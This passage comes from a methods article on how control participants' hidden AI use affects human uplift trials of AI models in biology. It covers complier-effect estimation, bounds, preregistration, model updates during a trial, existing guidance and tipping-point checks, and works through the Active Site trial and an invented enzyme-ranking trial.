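The CACE formula sorts participants into users and non-users, but some people ask a chatbot one question and others use it all day. The estimate therefore depends on how much use analysts require before they count someone as a user. *Instrumental Variable Methods to Target Hypothetical Estimands With Longitudinal Repeated Measures Data*, which applies the method to a drug trial, warns that the assumption that assignment affects outcomes only through adherence depends heavily on how analysts define adherence.

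A strict definition of AI use makes the estimate too high, because the formula attributes light users' gains to heavy users. Suppose 30 of the 90 AI users in the treatment arm and 10 of the 20 in the control arm used it only lightly, but gained as much as the heavy users. If analysts count only heavy users, the difference in use falls to 50 points (60% minus 10%), and the estimate rises to 28 points.

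A very loose definition has the same effect. If analysts count everyone who saw any AI output, including an unwanted AI overview, the figures might be 95% and 50%, and the estimate would be 31 points. The classification described earlier avoids both extremes by counting a request for help with scored work as substantial use. Cui and colleagues counted developers as adopters from their first use of Copilot, so their estimate includes people who tried it and stopped.

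Another option is to divide the difference in scores by the difference in the average amount of use. Suppose the task has ten scored decisions, and participants asked AI about an average of 4.0 of them in the treatment arm and 0.5 in the control arm. The estimate is then 14 ÷ 3.5, or 4 points per decision on which participants asked AI. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects*, extended the method to treatments that vary in intensity. The result is an average of the effects of each additional unit of use, weighted most heavily toward the amounts of use that assignment changed for the most people. It doesn't show whether the first question to AI helped more than the tenth.

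Minutes of use would also be a poor unit here. Suppose the treatment arm averaged 200 minutes with a chatbot and the control arm averaged 2, because the 20 controls who used one asked a single question each. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in minutes and scaling up to 200 minutes gives an effect of 14.1 points. That would imply contamination had barely reduced the measured effect, even though those 20 controls gained as much as anyone else in the invented trial.

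### What happens when reviewers miss some use

If reviewers detect only half of the 20 controls who used AI, the difference in use appears to be 80 points instead of 70, and the estimate falls from 20 points to 17.5. If they detect none, it falls to 15.6. Missed use therefore brings back part of the error the formula was meant to remove. False alarms raise the estimate. If reviewers find all 20 users but also flag 10 controls who did not use AI, it rises to 23.3.

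The figure of 17.5 also appeared in the table on weaker chatbots, where it was correct. The estimate can be the same whether reviewers find every user of a weak chatbot or miss half the users of a strong one, but in the second case it is too low. Analysts therefore have to consider missed use and the strength of the controls' tools together.

Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment by Cui and colleagues after laying off 42% of the participants. For the remaining 204 developers, nobody had recorded whether controls used Copilot during roughly the first six months. The team assumed that none had, although up to 10% might have, and called the resulting estimates conservative. The estimate for pull requests was a 39% drop, but it was far too imprecise to be informative. In a safety trial, analysts should also calculate the estimate using the highest plausible rate of hidden use. If 40% of the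 invented trial's controls had used AI, for example, the estimate would be 14 ÷ 0.50, or 28 points.

### Whom the estimate leaves out

The CACE applies to only 70% of the people in the invented trial. It excludes never-takers, who may not matter much for safety because they wouldn't use the model anyway. Excluding always-takers is more serious. A scientist who can't or won't stop using AI for two days may be among the most skilled at using it, and a capable attacker might be more like her than like a colleague who gives it up easily. If always-takers gain more than compliers, the CACE understates how much the model helps skilled users. But always-takers might gain less if they are already so skilled in biology that the model adds little. Under an additional assumption about trends over time, the Copilot study found that the average effect on everyone who used Copilot was smaller than the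 CACE at Microsoft but larger at Accenture.

Who counts as a complier also depends on the trial. With a supervisor in the room, some of the 20 always-takers would have worked without AI, which would make them compliers. Two trials of the same model can therefore have different CACEs even if both are accurate, because stricter supervision changes which scientists the estimate covers.

Bounds show how far the missing groups could move the overall average. Analysts calculate them by replacing each unknown result with the most extreme possible values. Without any assumptions, the range for a pass-or-fail task is always 100 points wide, which makes it nearly useless. In the invented trial, the average effect of AI on all participants would lie between −36 and 64 points.

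The assumptions behind the CACE make the range much narrower. Compliers contribute 0.70 × 20, or 14 points, to the average effect. Always-takers succeed 70% of the time with AI and could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time without it, so AI's effect on them is between −30 and 70 points. Never-takers succeed 20% of the time without AI, so its effect on them would be between −20 and 80 points. Weighting each group by its size gives an average effect between 6 and 36 points. If AI never turns a success into a failure, the lower end rises to 14.

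The width of such a range depends on how many people would ignore their assignment. In the Norwegian screening trial, about a third of the people invited did not attend. Swanson and colleagues calculated that the effect of screening everyone on the 10-year risk of bowel cancer lay between a reduction of 0.6 percentage points and an increase of 37. The upper figure is implausible because it requires that nearly everyone who stayed away would have developed cancer if screened. Further assumptions about those people narrow the range.

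Analysts of an uplift trial can narrow their bounds in a similar way. Suppose experts agree that AI could not lower any group's success rate on the task or raise it by more than 40 points. The average effect in the invented trial then lies between 14 and 26 points. That whole range is below a 30-point threshold a developer might set. But the bounds don't account for chance variation, and with 100 people per arm, the interval around the compliers' effect alone reaches almost 40 points.

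## Registering the plan and judging a published trial

Registering a trial's plan means filing a dated copy that others can check later. This makes it harder for analysts to choose a method because they like the answer it gives. Readers can compare the plan with what the organizers did and work out whether hidden AI use could have changed the conclusion.

### What to fix before the first session

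The plan should settle seven questions about AI use in the control arm. The examples below use an invented trial. In it, biologists with doctorates do the two-day enzyme-ranking task described earlier and pass if their ranking is accurate enough. The developer will add safeguards if using the model raises the pass rate by at least 30 percentage points.

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rule on AI use | No chatbots, AI search modes or coding assistants for controls, at any hour, from receiving the task to handing it in; list of tools attached |
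| Monitoring | Screen recordings on study laptops in both arms; a questionnaire at the start and end of each session |
| What counts as a breach | One request for AI help with scored work; two reviewers who don't know the scores decide |
| Main estimand | Difference in pass rates between everyone assigned to each arm, whatever they used |
| Secondary analyses | Effect on compliers, compared with the 30-point limit; effect of the highest plausible hidden use |
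| Expected AI use | 95% of the treatment arm and 10% of controls, from a pilot |
| Sample size | 60 per arm |

The organizers expect 30% of people to pass without AI and 60% with it. If everyone followed their assignment, 42 people per arm would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With the AI use they expect in each arm, the pass rates would be 33% and 58.5%, and the trial would need 59 people per arm for the same chance.

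Some details of the plan shouldn't be public while the trial is running, because participants could learn which sessions nobody will review and the task itself may be sensitive. When developers state in advance which results would change their conclusions, McCaslin and colleagues accept either a public registration or one shared with a credible third party. Organizers could likewise share the monitoring plan with a credible third party and publish it after the trial.

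Organizers can change a plan if they record when and why. Hong and colleagues registered the Active Site trial before participants began. They registered a separate statistical plan after the start, but before anyone analyzing the data knew who was in which arm. This plan replaced the original statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. They also lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received so little DNA, and they did this before the assignments were revealed. Their sample-size calculation allowed for dropout but not for contamination.

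### When a new model or search feature appears

Developers release models so often that any trial lasting more than a few days needs a rule for handling new ones. In the Active Site trial, the treatment arm got GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models. Paskov and colleagues say that the comparison between arms can remain sound if such a change reaches all treatment participants at once. The comparison may suffer if only some of them get the new version.

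A developer can also change a model without renaming it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing many more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Organizers therefore need a guarantee from the developer to keep the version fixed. They can also ask the model the same few test questions every day to see whether its answers change.

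If the control arm's ban describes what the prohibited tools do, it already covers a new chatbot, but staff still need to block the chatbot on study devices, add it to the questionnaire and tell participants that day. A new search feature is harder to handle. If the link-only results page starts showing AI answers, organizers can move both arms to another search engine. If there is no good alternative, they should log who saw the answers, keep everyone in the main analysis and compare results from before and after the change. Allowing the feature halfway through would give the control arm two baselines. If the baseline was the internet in its current form, the feature is already allowed and organizers only need to record the date of the change.

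Trials that enroll people in waves should assign participants to both arms within each wave. Otherwise, if most controls work in March and most treatment participants in May, a model released in April could affect one arm much more than the other.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting thresholds in advance for reviewing, pausing or stopping a trial. In the enzyme trial, researchers might pause enrollment if four of the first 20 controls ask a chatbot for help, then fix the safeguard that failed. Whoever decides whether to pause shouldn't see the scores, and the four controls should stay in the main analysis.

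### What current guidance asks for

Three documents give advice on control participants' AI use, but none is a finished standard. STREAM's 28 criteria cover tests of models rather than trials with people, so McCaslin and colleagues put preliminary advice on uplift trials in its Appendix B. *Principles and Guidelines* has 33 guidelines that nobody has yet tested in practice. Paskov and colleagues report what 16 practitioners told them in July and August 2025 but don't endorse particular remedies. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company.

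The documents aren't fully independent of one another or of the trials they might help to judge. Luca Righetti co-wrote STREAM and the Active Site paper, and Shen Zhou Hong co-wrote the Active Site paper and the interview study.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that controls may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that performance bonuses give them a reason to. They also mention unclear instructions and carelessness as causes. They recommend devices with monitoring tools, and say that trial reports should generally describe the measures taken against contamination, but only that it "may also be helpful" to document notable cases of it. A developer could follow that advice by describing its firewall in detail without reporting how many controls got around it.

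*Principles and Guidelines* is more specific. It asks researchers to track AI use with tools such as activity logs and screen recordings, and to verify that controls did not use AI. It also recommends that they define violations with examples, decide beforehand which violations lead to exclusion, and check whether the results depend on compliance or on changes to the AI system. But its sample-size guideline doesn't mention contamination. Its template for stating a result includes what the treatment was compared with, and a researcher could write "internet only" there even if a fifth of controls had used a chatbot.

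The practitioners' remedies include restricted Chromebooks, blocked websites, staggered schedules and recruiting people who are unlikely to meet. Several practitioners thought incentives to comply mattered as much as monitoring. Some proposed a post-trial amnesty in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers could exclude their data.

| Question | McCaslin and colleagues | *Principles and Guidelines* | Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues |
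|---|---|---|---|
| How should organizers look for AI use? | Monitored devices | Logs, browser extensions, recordings | Monitoring, plus an amnesty |
| What should happen to a rule-breaker's data? | No advice | Intention-to-treat analysis first, then the effect on compliers | Remove them |
| How much contamination is too much? | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The second row shows a real conflict. *Principles and Guidelines* has the better default, because removing rule-breakers can bias the result, as the invented trial of 200 biologists showed. An amnesty is still a good way to learn how many controls used AI, as long as analysts keep those people in the main comparison.

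Researchers also disagree about how much statistical evidence to require. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. With a two-sided test at that threshold, the Active Site plan would have needed about 147 people per arm instead of 75, or about 211 if 15% of controls used AI. A safety trial that adopts the stricter threshold without enrolling enough additional people is more likely to miss a real effect.

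*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes, after a pilot at Los Alamos, that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It favors describing in detail how AI changes what people do, and argues that nobody currently uses such studies to make a simple yes-or-no decision. Amazon's 10% rule comes close to such a decision. Still, the paper's approach suits a trial with six controls, where describing what each person asked a chatbot and did with the answer is more informative than a test with almost no power.

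### The tipping-point check

A tipping-point check asks how many controls would have had to use AI for the conclusion to change. It needs a limit that matters for the decision, such as the uplift at which a developer would add safeguards. If AI helps everyone equally, the earlier formula for the measured difference can be rearranged:

> tipping point = share of treatment arm using AI − (measured difference ÷ limit)

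In the Active Site trial, the gap for cell culture was 13.5 points. Hong and colleagues set no limit, so suppose a developer had chosen 20 points. If everyone in the treatment arm used AI, the tipping point is 1 − 13.5 ÷ 20, or 32.5% of controls, which is about 25 of the 76. Only four reported using AI, so reaching the tipping point would mean that fewer than one in six users reported it. With a limit of 15 points, the tipping point is 10%, or about eight people. That is quite plausible, since it would mean that only half of the users had not reported their use.

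The same assumptions give the effect at different rates of use:

| Controls who used AI | Cell culture | 95% interval | Core tasks (main outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 points | −1.8 to 28.1 | −1.4 points |
| 5.3% (the four who reported it) | 14.3 points | −1.9 to 29.7 | −1.5 points |
| 14.5% (also the seven who gave no answer) | 15.8 points | −2.1 to 32.9 | −1.6 points |
| 20% | 16.9 points | −2.3 to 35.1 | −1.7 points |

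Two treatment participants left within 48 hours without using the AI tools. Adjusting for them raises the two figures from 14.3 to 14.7 and from 16.9 to 17.4.

Readers should also apply the check to the upper end of the interval. For cell culture, that end was 28.1 points, so the trial could not rule out a 20-point effect even if no control had used AI. It could rule out a 30-point effect only if fewer than five controls had used AI, and four said they had.

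Rescaling can't make the cell-culture result statistically significant, but readers can also estimate what the result would have been if nobody in the control arm had used AI. Forty-two controls succeeded at cell culture. If one of them would have failed without a chatbot, the P value (the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference) would have been about 0.04 instead of 0.059, which is below the 0.05 threshold for significance. Nothing suggests that this happened. To meet the 0.005 standard, about seven of the 42 would have to have needed AI to succeed.

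On the main outcome, however, controls did slightly better at completing the core tasks. Correcting for simple dilution only makes that difference larger, so it can't reveal uplift. Selective AI use could still have hidden uplift, because only five controls completed the tasks. If two of them had done so only because of AI, the treatment arm would have been ahead without that help. But contamination can't have hidden a statistically significant benefit, because only four people in the treatment arm succeeded. Even if all five controls had depended on AI, a comparison of four successes against none would have given a P value of about 0.06. The trial could still have missed a real effect through low power alone.

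Selective use also affects the cell-culture check. If the controls who used AI gained twice the average, perhaps because they asked only when stuck, about 12 of them could hide a 20-point effect, instead of 25. If their chatbots were weaker than the treatment arm's, hiding the effect would take more of them. Readers can rarely tell which applies, so the calculation is worth doing both ways.

### Checking a published trial

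A reader can do most of the following from the paper and its registered plan:

- Find out which tools controls could use, whether their search engine showed AI answers, and whether the ban covered evenings.
- Compare the date of the plan with the date of the first session, and look for later changes.
- Add up the hours when nobody was monitoring participants.
- Count the controls whose AI use is unknown as well as those known to have used it.
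- Look for the result that includes everyone as assigned. Give less weight to one that leaves out rule-breakers.
- Work out the tipping point for both the estimate and the upper end of its interval, then compare it with the number of controls who could plausibly have used AI.
- If the paper says nothing about contamination, don't assume there was none.

A report on the invented enzyme trial could cover all of this in one paragraph:

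> The trial compared 60 biologists who had the model with 60 who had ordinary internet access but were not allowed to use chatbots, AI search modes or coding assistants at any hour. Screen recordings covered 93% of session time in both arms, and participants completed a questionnaire at the start and end of each session. Two reviewers who did not know the scores found that 7 controls (12%) had asked AI for help with scored work. Five of the seven had used a phone or home computer and reported it themselves. Another 11 controls saw an AI overview but did not use it. In the treatment arm, 57 people (95%) used the model. Counting everyone as assigned, 34 treatment participants (57%) and 21 controls (35%) passed, a difference of 22 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 39). The estimated effect on compliers was 26 points (5 to 47). The recordings did not cover phones or evenings, so some AI use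 probably went undetected. If 14 controls had used AI instead of 7, the estimate for compliers would exceed the registered limit of 30 points. Even with 7, the confidence interval includes 30 points, so the trial does not show that the model's effect is below the limit.
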